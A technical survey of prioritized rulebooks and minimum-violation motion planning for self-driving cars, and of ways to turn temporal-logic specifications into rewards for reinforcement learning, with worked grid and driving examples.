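*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. In the paper, a rule is any function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, the degree to which x violates the rule. An outcome is the complete record of how the car and everyone around it moved. Every outcome counts as feasible, even a collision, because a car may have to choose between options that are all terrible.

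Each rule can have its own measure of violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer the time spent above the limit to a score that records only whether the car ever exceeded it. Multiplying that time by the greatest excess speed also accounts for how far the car exceeded the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least brake.

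A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a ranking. For any two rules, one can rank above the other, they can rank equally, or they can have no ranking relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. When one rule in every pair ranks above the other, this ordering of outcomes is the lexicographic order of 2013.

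Their example is a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. The lane rule and the clearance rule lie between them, unranked against each other. Path a is blocked, so it ranks below the other three, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. This ordering doesn't decide between b and c, because b breaks only the clearance rule of the two middle rules and c breaks only the lane rule. Ranking the lane rule above the clearance rule makes b the best path, and the opposite ranking makes it c. The planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, passed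 a stationary vehicle closely within the lane under the first ranking and crossed the lane boundary under the second.

Because a rulebook can leave some rules unranked, one party can set the important priorities and another can fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues allow three changes to a rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example by a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contains. Adding a new rule higher up could reverse one.

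If a rulebook consists of two rules of equal rank, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is no worse on both. The same is true if the two rules are unranked. A small violation of one rule can make up for a large violation of the other only after someone merges the rules and chooses their weights.

### Who should rank them

nuTonomy's own software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard every other priority between groups as open to discussion. In their view, the priorities that concern safety and liability belong in national and global regulation, after a public debate, and engineers should not choose them.

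One of their experiments is a good argument for this. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 metres to stop. With a single collision rule that minimizes impact speed, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where the longer path gives it more room to brake. If a rule against at-fault collisions instead ranks above a rule against collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. This ranking makes the impact harder but reduces the owner's liability, so a manufacturer has an obvious interest in the choice.

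The ranking can also come from people's judgments of particular cases. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, sorts the rules into groups and starts from a default ranking of the groups. People mark which of several trajectories they prefer, and a program then repeatedly swaps the priorities of two groups to bring the ranking closer to these preferences. Users can also set priorities themselves, for instance by moving progress above the road rules for an ambulance on duty. The marked preferences only help with conflicts that occur in those trajectories. For other conflicts, the default ranking, which a person had to write, still applies.

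### Prioritized safety specifications

In their 2020 paper, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues took the ranking as given and worked on making planning faster. Their motivating example uses two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks. Drivers should leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and they must not cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is parked beside such a line and the lane is too narrow for both vehicles and the gap, a car cannot pass without breaking one of the two rules.

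They define a prioritized safety specification as a tuple P = (Π, Φ, Ψ, ρ):

- Π is the set of atomic propositions.
- Φ is the set of rules, each a temporal logic formula over Π.
- Ψ = (Ψ₀, …, Ψ_N) sorts the rules into priority classes, with the most important first.
- ρ gives each rule a weight, which is a natural number.

For a trajectory x that produces the timed word ω, the level of unsafety of class Ψᵢ is the weighted sum λ(ω, Ψᵢ) = Σ ρ(φ) · λ(ω, φ) over the rules φ in the class. The cost vector is

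J(x) = (λ(ω, Ψ₀), …, λ(ω, Ψ_N), F(x)),

where F(x) is the travel time. The planner looks for the trajectory to the goal whose vector comes first in lexicographic order.

So far this is close to the formalism of 2013, but it adds a restriction on the rules. Each must have the form G P, "always P", where P combines propositions p and expressions X p ("p at the next letter") with "and", "or" and "not". Repeating a letter of the word, or deleting a repeat, must also not change whether the word satisfies the rule. A planner can check such a rule by looking at two consecutive letters at a time, so it doesn't need an automaton to remember what happened earlier. In practice, the program replaces every X p with "p holds in the second letter of the pair" and every other p with "p holds in the first". This gives an ordinary Boolean formula, which the program evaluates on each connection between two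 sampled states to get that connection's cost.

MVRRT*, the 2013 algorithm, takes time proportional to m² n log n for n samples, where m is the number of states of the combined rule automaton. Without the automaton, the time is proportional to n log n, the same as for a motion planner with no rules. The restriction excludes some rules, such as "Enter region 4 only after region 5", because two neighbouring letters can't show whether the robot visited region 5 long ago. But according to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the restricted class covers every rule enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars.

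### Seconds or events

The 2020 paper also changes how a planner measures a violation. Suppose the word has letters l₀, l₁, … with durations d₀, d₁, …. The new level of unsafety is the sum of the costs at every position i where the pair lᵢlᵢ₊₁ breaks the rule. If no next letter could have satisfied the rule, the state is unsafe and the cost is the duration dᵢ. If another next letter would have satisfied it, the transition is at fault and the cost is 1.

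Wongpiromsarn and colleagues illustrate the difference with the rule G(p₀ → X p₀), "always, if p₀ then next p₀", and a word of two letters, {p₀} for d₀ seconds and then {p₁} for d₁ seconds. The word breaks the rule because p₀ does not hold in the second letter. Under the 2013 definition, the planner may delete either letter. Deleting the first leaves {p₁}, to which the rule doesn't apply, and deleting the second leaves {p₀}, which satisfies the rule because the word ends there, so the level of unsafety is the smaller of d₀ and d₁. Under the 2020 definition, the level is 1 whatever the durations, because another {p₀} could have followed the first.

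If p₀ means "in the right lane", a car that spends 40 seconds there and then 5 seconds in the left lane has a level of 5 by the first measure and 1 by the second. A planner that minimizes the first shortens the stay in one lane or the other, while a planner that minimizes the second changes lanes less often. Reyes Castro and colleagues had already used a special construction to count line crossings as single events. In the new definition, the form of the rule determines whether a violation is measured by its duration or counted as a single event.

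In the ten-cell grid, the choice can change the best route. Suppose each cell takes one second and the rules for A and B are in one class with weight 1. Under the rules G ¬A and G ¬B, the low road breaks the rules for 3 seconds and the high road for 2, so the agent takes the high road. If the rules instead forbid entering the regions, G(¬A → X ¬A) and G(¬B → X ¬B), the low road has one forbidden entry and the high road has two, so the agent takes the low road. A class that contains both kinds of rule adds seconds to events, so its weights must also set how many seconds count as much as one lane change.

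When no rule contains "next", the planner's trajectory converges to the optimal one with probability 1 as the number of samples grows. The proof requires bounded costs, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues can't guarantee for rules with "next", including all rules that count lane changes. Even with such rules, the planner still finds the best trajectory among those it has sampled.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated car with constant speed and a limited turning circle, which had to pass a stationary vehicle on a two-lane road. The first priority class contained the rule against collisions, and the second contained the rule to stay on the road. The clearance rule and the lane rule shared the third class, and all four weights were 1. After 40 rounds with 20 new samples each, the version that stores its samples as a tree had found a path with cost (0, 0, 12.7, 37.0), and a version that keeps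 more connections between the samples had found one with cost (0, 0, 11.9, 35.5). Both quickly found paths that avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The planner minimized the total time spent violating the clearance and lane rules, so neither took precedence.

For real traffic, they recommend keeping the samples from one planning round to the next. Each round then updates the car's position and the costs, and adds new samples. They prefer replanning to computing a strategy for every possible behaviour of other drivers, because such a strategy may leave the car without a valid move if someone does something the model excludes. A planner that keeps replanning always has a least bad path if some sampled path reaches the goal. That path may not stay good for long, since a parked vehicle can move off while the car is overtaking it. A similar situation led to a collision between the Cornell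 and MIT cars in the 2007 race.

### Ranked preferences when actions can fail

All these planners assume that the car's own actions have deterministic outcomes. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) instead planned in labelled MDPs with known probabilities. They added two operators to LTL on finite words. An ordered disjunction means "the first if possible, otherwise at least the second". A prioritized conjunction requires both of its parts and gives the first part's preferences priority over the second's.

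A word satisfies such a formula to a degree k, where 1 is best. For the formula "visit b, or failing that, a or c", a word that contains b has degree 1, and a word that contains a or c but not b has degree 2. If a formula has n degrees, the dissatisfaction score is k/(n + 1), or 1 if the word fails the formula, so the possible scores in this example are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the two parts of a prioritized conjunction are satisfied to degrees i and j, the combined degree is n₂(i − 1) + j, where n₂ is the number of degrees the second part has. When each part has two degrees, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) get degrees 1 to 4, so they are ranked lexicographically.

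The program builds an automaton for each temporal formula, runs the automata side by side, and combines them with the MDP into a product. The agent can stop at any time and then receives a reward of n + 1 − k, or 0 if it has failed the formula. Li and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected dissatisfaction score.

Their tests used an 8 × 8 grid where holes trap the robot and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They compared the policy for "b, or failing that, a or c" with a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching any of the three. From most starting cells, the ranked policy was more likely to reach b, while the other was more likely to reach a or c. Each problem took at most 0.1 seconds to solve.

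The expected score ranks policies less strictly than the formula ranks words. For the two-step preference, the rewards are 2 for b and 1 for a or c. An agent that can reach a with certainty will still try for b if its chance of reaching b exceeds one half, even if failing would leave it with nothing. If the user adds a third, even less attractive alternative, the rewards become 3, 2 and 1, and the agent tries for b only if that chance exceeds two thirds, although the user's opinion of b and a has not changed. The score also gives no partial credit for a conjunction. In one test, an extra hole cut off region a, so a robot starting in the upper left corner could no longer complete the second part of its task. Its expected reward from there was zero, whatever it did about the more important first part.

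### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

Li and colleagues record which alternative the agent achieved, and the earlier planners record how long or how often it broke a rule. None of these measures distinguishes a car with one wheel on the line from a car entirely in the oncoming lane. Signal temporal logic does, because its propositions are inequalities such as "the distance to the lane boundary is at least 0", and the size of a violation is the amount by which the inequality fails. The usual measure takes only the worst moment of a trajectory, so a car that leaves its lane and returns scores the same as one that drifts equally far and stays out. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* therefore combines the size of the violation with the time until it ends.

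A strict ranking becomes hard to defend when violations are measured this finely. The paper compares the violation scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Under lexicographic order, the first is better because it is 0.001 lower on the more important rule, despite 98 more units of violation on the other. This would hold for any number in place of 100.

The paper's remedy is to divide each cost into intervals and compare only the intervals. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can then count as the same violation, while 10 km/h counts as a worse one. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same interval, the comparison moves to the second rule, but if a boundary lies between them, the original problem remains.

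Intervals also make the computation easier. No fixed set of weights reproduces the lexicographic order for durations, but powers of two work again when each rule has a limited number of levels. In the paper's overtaking example, collision has levels 0 to 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and lane violation 0 to 3, which take one, three and two binary digits. Writing these digits one after another gives a single number that an ordinary solver can minimize. A path with levels (0, 1, 1) gets 5, a path that stays in its lane but makes little progress, (0, 5, 0), gets 20, and a path with a collision, (1, 4, 0), gets 48.

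The main experiment used 1,750 traffic scenarios and 12 ranked rules. The two highest, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, were either kept or broken, and the other ten had 31 levels of violation each. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The standard method, which optimizes one rule after another and holds each result fixed for the next, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced almost equally good plans. The failure rate partly reflects the implementation, which discarded every random sample that did worse on an earlier rule. In a simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in. The car followed each plan for 0.2 seconds before making a new one, so the planner, at 0.38 seconds per plan on a workstation, would need to be about twice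 as fast to keep up.

In a second experiment, on 10,000 small problems with eight rules, using more intervals brought the result closer to the strict lexicographic optimum. Very fine intervals are therefore suitable for approximating the strict optimum, but not for avoiding it when it seems absurd.

### Weights and thresholds

The older reply to this objection is to put rules that should trade off against each other into one class and weight them, as in the overtaking simulation with its clearance and lane rules. For a car that must change lanes shortly before a junction, Censi and colleagues merged a rule that penalizes changing lanes close to the junction with one that penalizes turning away from the lane's direction. When they gave the second rule a weight above zero, the planner chose a different path. The ranking between classes is still strict, though, so the user has to decide which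 rules may never be traded off. Suitable weights also vary considerably between traffic situations.

A more recent reply, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), keeps the ranking but gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. Only the excess, max(risk − threshold, 0), enters the comparison. If two trajectories both have risk below the threshold for an important rule, they tie on it and are compared on the next rule.

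This also makes it possible to compare a small chance of a serious violation with a certain minor one, which the 2013 definitions could not do. Suppose one path has a 1% chance of putting the car on the sidewalk for 2 seconds, and the other is certain to keep it in the left lane for a minute. If the risk is the expected time on the sidewalk, it is 0.02 seconds for the first path. With a threshold of 0.05 seconds, both paths are acceptable under the sidewalk rule, and the car takes the first because it avoids the left lane. If the risk is the average over the worst 1% of cases, it is 2 seconds for the first path, and the car takes the second. The choice of risk measure can therefore matter as much as the ranking. When no path meets the threshold, any reduction of the excess, however small, again outweighs all the lower-ranked rules.

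*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds an algorithm that searches for the best policy under such a rulebook. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer may be from the optimum, if the user knows a limit on how fast each risk changes from one policy to the next. The algorithm needs a complete ranking, so it first fills the rulebook's gaps. This is always possible without contradicting the rulebook's existing preferences, and the best policy under the completed ranking is also optimal under the original one. But a rulebook can usually be completed in several ways, so whoever fills the gaps may be choosing between different behaviours, like the paths b and c around the obstacle.

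## Turning temporal formulas into rewards, from 2014

The planners described so far use a model of where each action leads, or at least with what probability. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such model, so it cannot search the product for a satisfying path. It can still run the automaton. After each move it observes the label of its cell and looks up the next automaton state, so it always knows its position in the product, even though nobody has built the product. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find a policy if someone supplies a reward for the product's states that makes the policy with the highest expected return also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

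Most of this work uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each move from s to s′ with reward R, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′.

Here s is a product state such as (t5, q₀), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The table converges to the Q-function of the best policy if γ is below 1, if α shrinks at a suitable rate, and if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Choosing the reward is the difficult part, and the first published rule for it was wrong.

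### Rewards from Rabin automata

That rule came from Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. Like Ding and colleagues, they used deterministic Rabin automata, which never guess. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets (Gᵢ, Bᵢ). It accepts an infinite word if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The reward for pair i copies this condition:

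- a positive reward w_G in every product state whose automaton state is in Gᵢ,
- a negative reward w_B in every product state whose automaton state is in Bᵢ,
- 0 everywhere else.

For F C ∧ G ¬A, one pair is enough, with G = {q₁} and B = {q₂}. The agent receives the reward w_G at every step after it reaches C and incurs the penalty w_B at every step after it enters A. If a formula needs several pairs, the agent learns a separate policy for each pair, and a program then checks which policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

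Their algorithm also estimates the transition probabilities as it runs. It pools counts from all product states that share a cell, because the chance of slipping doesn't depend on the automaton state. After a safety violation it resets the automaton, because an agent in the trap state could learn nothing more about the task. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent learned to keep visiting A and B forever while avoiding C, with rewards of 500 and −500 and γ = 0.98.

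The larger test was a road network with two traffic signals, whose product had 11,840 states. The formula required that two links eventually have at most 30 waiting vehicles and stay that way, that the queues on two other links become short infinitely often, and that one signal stay red for at least three steps whenever it turned red. A fixed cycle of lights failed to satisfy the formula. A policy computed from an inaccurate traffic model did better but still failed, and after further learning on the true model it often succeeded.

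Sadigh and colleagues also stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every optimal policy does too, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They left open whether maximizing the reward also yields the policy most likely to satisfy the formula when no policy can satisfy it with probability 1.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem is false, using two small counterexamples. (Omega-regular tasks are those that a Büchi automaton can describe, a slightly larger class than LTL.) The first counterexample has four cells in a square: a start, two good cells next to it, and a bad cell in the opposite corner. The task is to settle in either good cell forever and never enter the bad one. The action "go" moves the agent along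 its row with probability p and along its column otherwise, and "rest" keeps it in place. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But the two good cells belong to different Rabin pairs, and each reward function gives reward for only one of them. An agent that lands in the other good cell therefore goes again and may enter the bad cell. With p = 1/2, the best policy under either reward succeeds with probability 2/3.

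In the second counterexample, the formula only requires infinitely many visits to a state, but the reward also depends on how frequent they are. In a simplified version, the agent must visit g infinitely often and can choose between two policies. The first always reaches g every ten steps. The second has an even chance of keeping the agent at g forever or trapping it in a room without g. The first policy earns w_G in a tenth of all steps and the second, on average, in half of them, so with γ close to 1 the agent chooses the second. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the Rabin pair for G F g has an empty set B.

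### Automata with a single guess

The first counterexample does not apply to Büchi automata, because they have no pairs to choose between. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every formula, and nondeterministic ones may require guesses, as the one for F G C does. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a compromise. They have two parts, and the second is deterministic and contains all accepting states or transitions. In the constructions used for learning, the first part is also deterministic, so only the jump from the first part to the second requires a guess.

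For F G C, the first part is a single state that loops on every letter. The second part has an accepting state that loops on letters containing C, and a trap state that every other letter leads to. The jump reads no letter, and the product treats it as an extra action. On the ten-cell grid, an agent in b5 can move in four directions or jump, and jumping commits it to staying in C.

An agent can learn to make this kind of guess by trial and error. If it jumps too early, it falls into the trap and earns nothing more in that episode, but it can jump later in the next one. It doesn't need to know the future, because F G C sets no deadline and the agent can wait to jump until it reaches a place where it can stay. Not every limit-deterministic automaton allows this, so Hahn and colleagues used a construction that provably preserves the highest achievable probability of success.

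Limit-deterministic automata can also be smaller than Rabin automata, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), the limit-deterministic automaton is only exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", and about as large as the Rabin automaton for other formulas.

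*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic automata, because Rabin automata and unrestricted Büchi automata each cause difficulties in learning. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses "good-for-MDP" automata, a wider class whose nondeterministic choices never lower the best achievable probability of satisfying the objective, and replaces discounting with the long-run average reward.

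### Paying for each accepting set

Hasanbeig and colleagues used a generalized version with several accepting sets F₁, …, F_f, all of which a run must visit infinitely often. Their program keeps a list of the sets the agent still has to visit, called the "accepting frontier". The agent earns a positive reward when it reaches a set on the list, and the program then removes that set. When the agent reaches the last set on the list, the list starts again with all the other sets. For the patrol G F B ∧ G F C, an agent that has just earned a reward at B earns no more there until it visits C.

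With one ordinary discount factor, the gamble still has a higher expected return under this reward than the slow, certain patrol. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention that discounting only at steps that earn a reward, and using a factor of 1 everywhere else, could fix this because the gaps between rewards would no longer matter. But with a factor of 1, Q-learning can't determine the value of a loop without rewards, because the update compares that value with itself and any number is consistent. For example, if every entry in the table starts at 1, the entries for a useless loop never fall.

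They argue that their method maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula if γ is "properly tuned". In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that the original version of this reward can miss a policy that succeeds with certainty. They say this can happen when the product has parts where the agent can stay without ever accepting. The room with no g is such a part.

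### Returns that approach a probability

Hahn and colleagues solved the frequency problem by adding a target state to the product. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, it jumps to the target with a small probability 1 − ζ, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Otherwise it continues as before. Without discounting, the agent's expected return is the probability that it reaches the target.

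An agent that passes accepting transitions infinitely often eventually reaches the target with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. The slow patrol is therefore worth 1 and the gamble 0.5, as they should be. The reward is too high only when the agent passes some accepting transitions on its way to a dead end. After 20 accepting transitions, it has reached the target with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.02 for ζ = 0.999. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

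If certain success is possible, any ζ works in theory, because even an overrated dead end is worth less than 1. In practice, the learner has to detect the difference. In one test, one action led to a dead end after a long chain of accepting transitions, and the other led to lasting success with no accepting transitions on the way. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two actions equally after 20,000 episodes, and an agent that mixed them succeeded half the time. With a high ζ, the agent chose correctly. On 21 small problems, the largest with 122 states before the automaton was added, the learned probabilities agreed with those computed by a model checker with full access to the environment.

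The reward is very sparse. With ζ = 0.99 and an accepting transition every ten steps, the agent takes about 1,000 steps on average to earn its single reward.

Bozkurt and colleagues pay the same amount in instalments. They use two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others:

- In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and γ_B discounts everything that follows.
- In any other state, the agent earns 0, and γ discounts everything that follows.

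With γ_B = 0.99, each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 0.01, whereas Hahn and colleagues' rule with ζ = 0.99 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. The expected rewards are equal, but the agent no longer depends on a rare event. The second factor, γ, is slightly below 1 so that Q-learning has a unique solution to converge to.

Suppose an accepting state recurs every 10 steps. From one visit to the next, γ_B discounts the return once and γ discounts it nine times. The return V from an accepting state therefore satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁹ V, which gives

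V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁹).

The correct value is 1, since this agent satisfies the formula with certainty. With γ_B = 0.99, the return depends on γ as follows:

| γ | Certain patrol, every ten steps | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.5 |

In the first row the two factors are equal, which is ordinary discounting, and the agent gambles. From the second row on, it chooses the patrol. V is roughly 1/(1 + 9r), where r = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B), so γ has to be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. Bozkurt and colleagues require r to go to 0 as γ goes to 1, and they prove that the return of every policy then approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. Once γ is above some threshold, the best policy under the reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The threshold depends on the environment, including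 the length of the gaps, so an agent that doesn't know the environment can't calculate it.

The proof also covers tasks that no policy can complete with certainty. For F C ∧ G ¬A on the slippery version of the ten-cell grid, the value of the starting state approaches 0.512, which is the best policy's probability of success. The agent therefore learns both what to do and how likely it is to succeed.

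Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes in their experiments. In the first experiment, a robot had to settle in a safe cell and avoid unsafe ones, and each move went sideways one time in five. The shortest route carried a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the robot learned a different route that almost surely avoided unsafe cells. In the second experiment, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, avoid a danger zone and notify an adult if the baby woke. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The robot learned a separate route for each stage of the task.

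### Remembering which sets the agent has visited

With several accepting sets the agent earns rewards more often, but only if the product records which sets it has already visited. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how the frontier reward can fail without such a record. Their robot has to keep entering two rooms, both from the same corridor, and must stay out of four others. The automaton for this formula has only one state besides the trap. Whenever the robot stands in the corridor, it is therefore in the same product state, and a policy that assigns one action to each state always sends it through the same door. (Hasanbeig and colleagues had argued that the frontier depends only on the automaton's current state. In this example the state stays the same while the frontier changes.)

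Oura and colleagues add a memory vector to the automaton, with one bit for each accepting set. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the agent visits the matching set, and all the bits return to 0 once the agent has visited every set. The agent earns a reward only for visiting a set whose bit is 0. In the corridor, the robot can now use the bits to determine which room is next.

An ordinary Büchi automaton can express the same task with a single accepting set, but it fixes the order of the visits, so an agent that enters the second room first earns nothing for it. With the memory vector, either order earns rewards, and in 100 learning sessions the robot converged faster. However, the memory vector makes the automaton larger by a factor of about (2ⁿ − 1)/n for n accepting sets, which is 1.5 for two sets and 10.5 for six. Oura and colleagues prove that, for γ close enough to 1, the method finds a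 policy with a positive probability of satisfying the formula, if one exists. They leave maximizing that probability to future work.

### Tasks that end, and reward machines

All these complications come from infinite words. Bozkurt and colleagues mention that formulas with a time limit or over finite words are a simpler alternative, since they translate directly into a reward.

LTL on finite words has the same operators, but the word ends when the episode ends. Every formula has a deterministic finite automaton, so the agent needs no guesses or Rabin pairs. It earns 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success, but a discount factor can make the agent prefer a faster route that succeeds less often. For example, with γ = 0.9, a six-move route that always succeeds is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, while a four-move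 route that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 0.9 · 0.9³ ≈ 0.656.

Finite words cannot express a task that never ends. On a finite word, G F C requires a C at or after every position, including the last one, so it is true exactly when the last letter contains C. The same holds for F G C. Patrolling C (G F C) and staying in C permanently (F G C) therefore both reduce to ending in C. The reward is also as sparse as possible, since it comes only once, at the end of each episode.

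In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which can reward an agent before it completes the task. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads labels like an automaton but has a reward on each transition. For F C ∧ G ¬A, the transition from q₀ to q₁ could give a reward of 1 and every transition into q₂ a reward of −1. For "visit B, then C", the machine could give 0.5 for each stage.

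Although the agent doesn't know the environment, it knows the machine, so it can also reuse its experience. After one move from t5 to b5, it can work out what would have happened in each of the machine's states and update the Q-values for (t5, q₀), (t5, q₁) and (t5, q₂) together. Sadigh and colleagues pool their counts for the same reason.

A reward machine can express any reward that depends on a finite summary of the labels so far, but the designer has to choose the reward values, and the policy that maximizes expected reward may not be the one most likely to finish the task. Suppose one policy always visits B and never C, while another completes both stages with probability 0.4 and otherwise completes neither. If each stage gives a reward of 0.5, the first policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the agent chooses the first, which never finishes the task.

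### Rewards from the degree of satisfaction

Another way to make rewards less sparse is to score how nearly a path satisfies the formula. Derya Aksaray and colleagues did this with Q-learning in 2016, and Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta worked on rewards from temporal logic in 2017. The usual score comes from signal temporal logic. An inequality's score is its margin, which is negative if the inequality fails. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

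Suppose a robot must at some point come within 1 metre of C and must always stay at least 0.5 metres from A. Three paths all fail:

| Path | Closest to C | Closest to A | Margin for C | Margin for A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 m | 0.7 m | −2.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| Second | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A reward for success alone would give each path 0. The score ranks the third path highest, so the agent has something to improve before it has ever succeeded. However, the score depends only on the worst margin. If the first path stayed twice as far from A, its score would still be −2.0.

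The score also requires numerical measurements and, in practice, a time limit. Since it depends on the whole path, the agent either receives it at the end or has to keep part of its history in its state. The policy with the highest average score may not have the highest probability of success. For example, a policy that scores 1.0 or −0.5 with equal probability averages 0.25 but fails half the time, while a policy that always scores 0.1 has a lower average but satisfies the formula every time.

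### Learning when no policy can satisfy the formula

A reward that approaches the probability of success gives no guidance when that probability is 0 for every policy. On the ten-cell grid, this happens with the task "reach C, never enter A, never enter B", because every route to C puts the automaton in its trap state.

It also happens with endless tasks that look feasible. Suppose an agent on the slippery grid has to travel back and forth between the start and C forever without entering A. Each crossing succeeds with probability at most 0.512, so the chance of completing n crossings is at most 0.512ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows. The same is true of any endless task with a small recurring risk.

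If no policy satisfies the formula, the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues is meant to find a policy that visits as many different accepting sets as possible. A robot that must patrol three rooms, one of them locked, would patrol the other two. The method fails when the formula has only one accepting set. For the task "visit a, and from there eventually b", an agent that cannot reach b gets no reward for visiting a.

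Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) adapted minimum violation to learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*. Unlike the 2013 planners, their method does not assume deterministic outcomes or a known model. Labels can also be random. For example, a cell may contain an obstacle with probability 0.1.

They replace the product with a relaxed product, in which the agent chooses two things at each step: a movement, and the letter that the automaton will read. That letter may differ from the true label. The violation cost of the step is the smallest number of propositions that would have to change for the true label to permit the same automaton transition. If the agent is in A and the automaton moves as if the cell were empty, the cost is 1. Since the agent can supply any letter it likes, the relaxed product always contains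 a way to keep accepting for ever. The reward for a step is

R = Λ − β · c,

where Λ is a positive constant in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, c is the violation cost, multiplied by the probability of the label, and β is a weight.

Applied to "reach C, never enter A, never enter B" on the ordinary grid, the definition has a surprising result:

| Policy | Letters changed | Total violation cost, ignoring discounting |
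|---|---|---|
| Low road to C | A to empty, three times | 3 |
| High road to C | B to empty, twice | 2 |
| Stay at the start | empty to C, once | 1 |

The policy with the lowest penalty is to pretend once that the start is C. The automaton then moves to its accepting state and stays there with no further penalty, so the agent never travels. In the safety-rule planners of 2013, the goal was a fixed requirement, and erasing letters could not produce a visit that never took place. Here, the goal can be violated for a penalty, just like the bans. The printed definition of Reyes Castro and colleagues had a related flaw.

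Cai and colleagues suggest a way around this for tasks with requirements that must hold. The designer splits the task into a hard part, which uses an ordinary product, and a soft part, which uses a relaxed product, and runs the two automata in parallel. If "reach C" is hard and the two bans are soft, the agent takes the high road and incurs a penalty of 2. All propositions still count equally, so a designer who cares more about A than about B must add weights.

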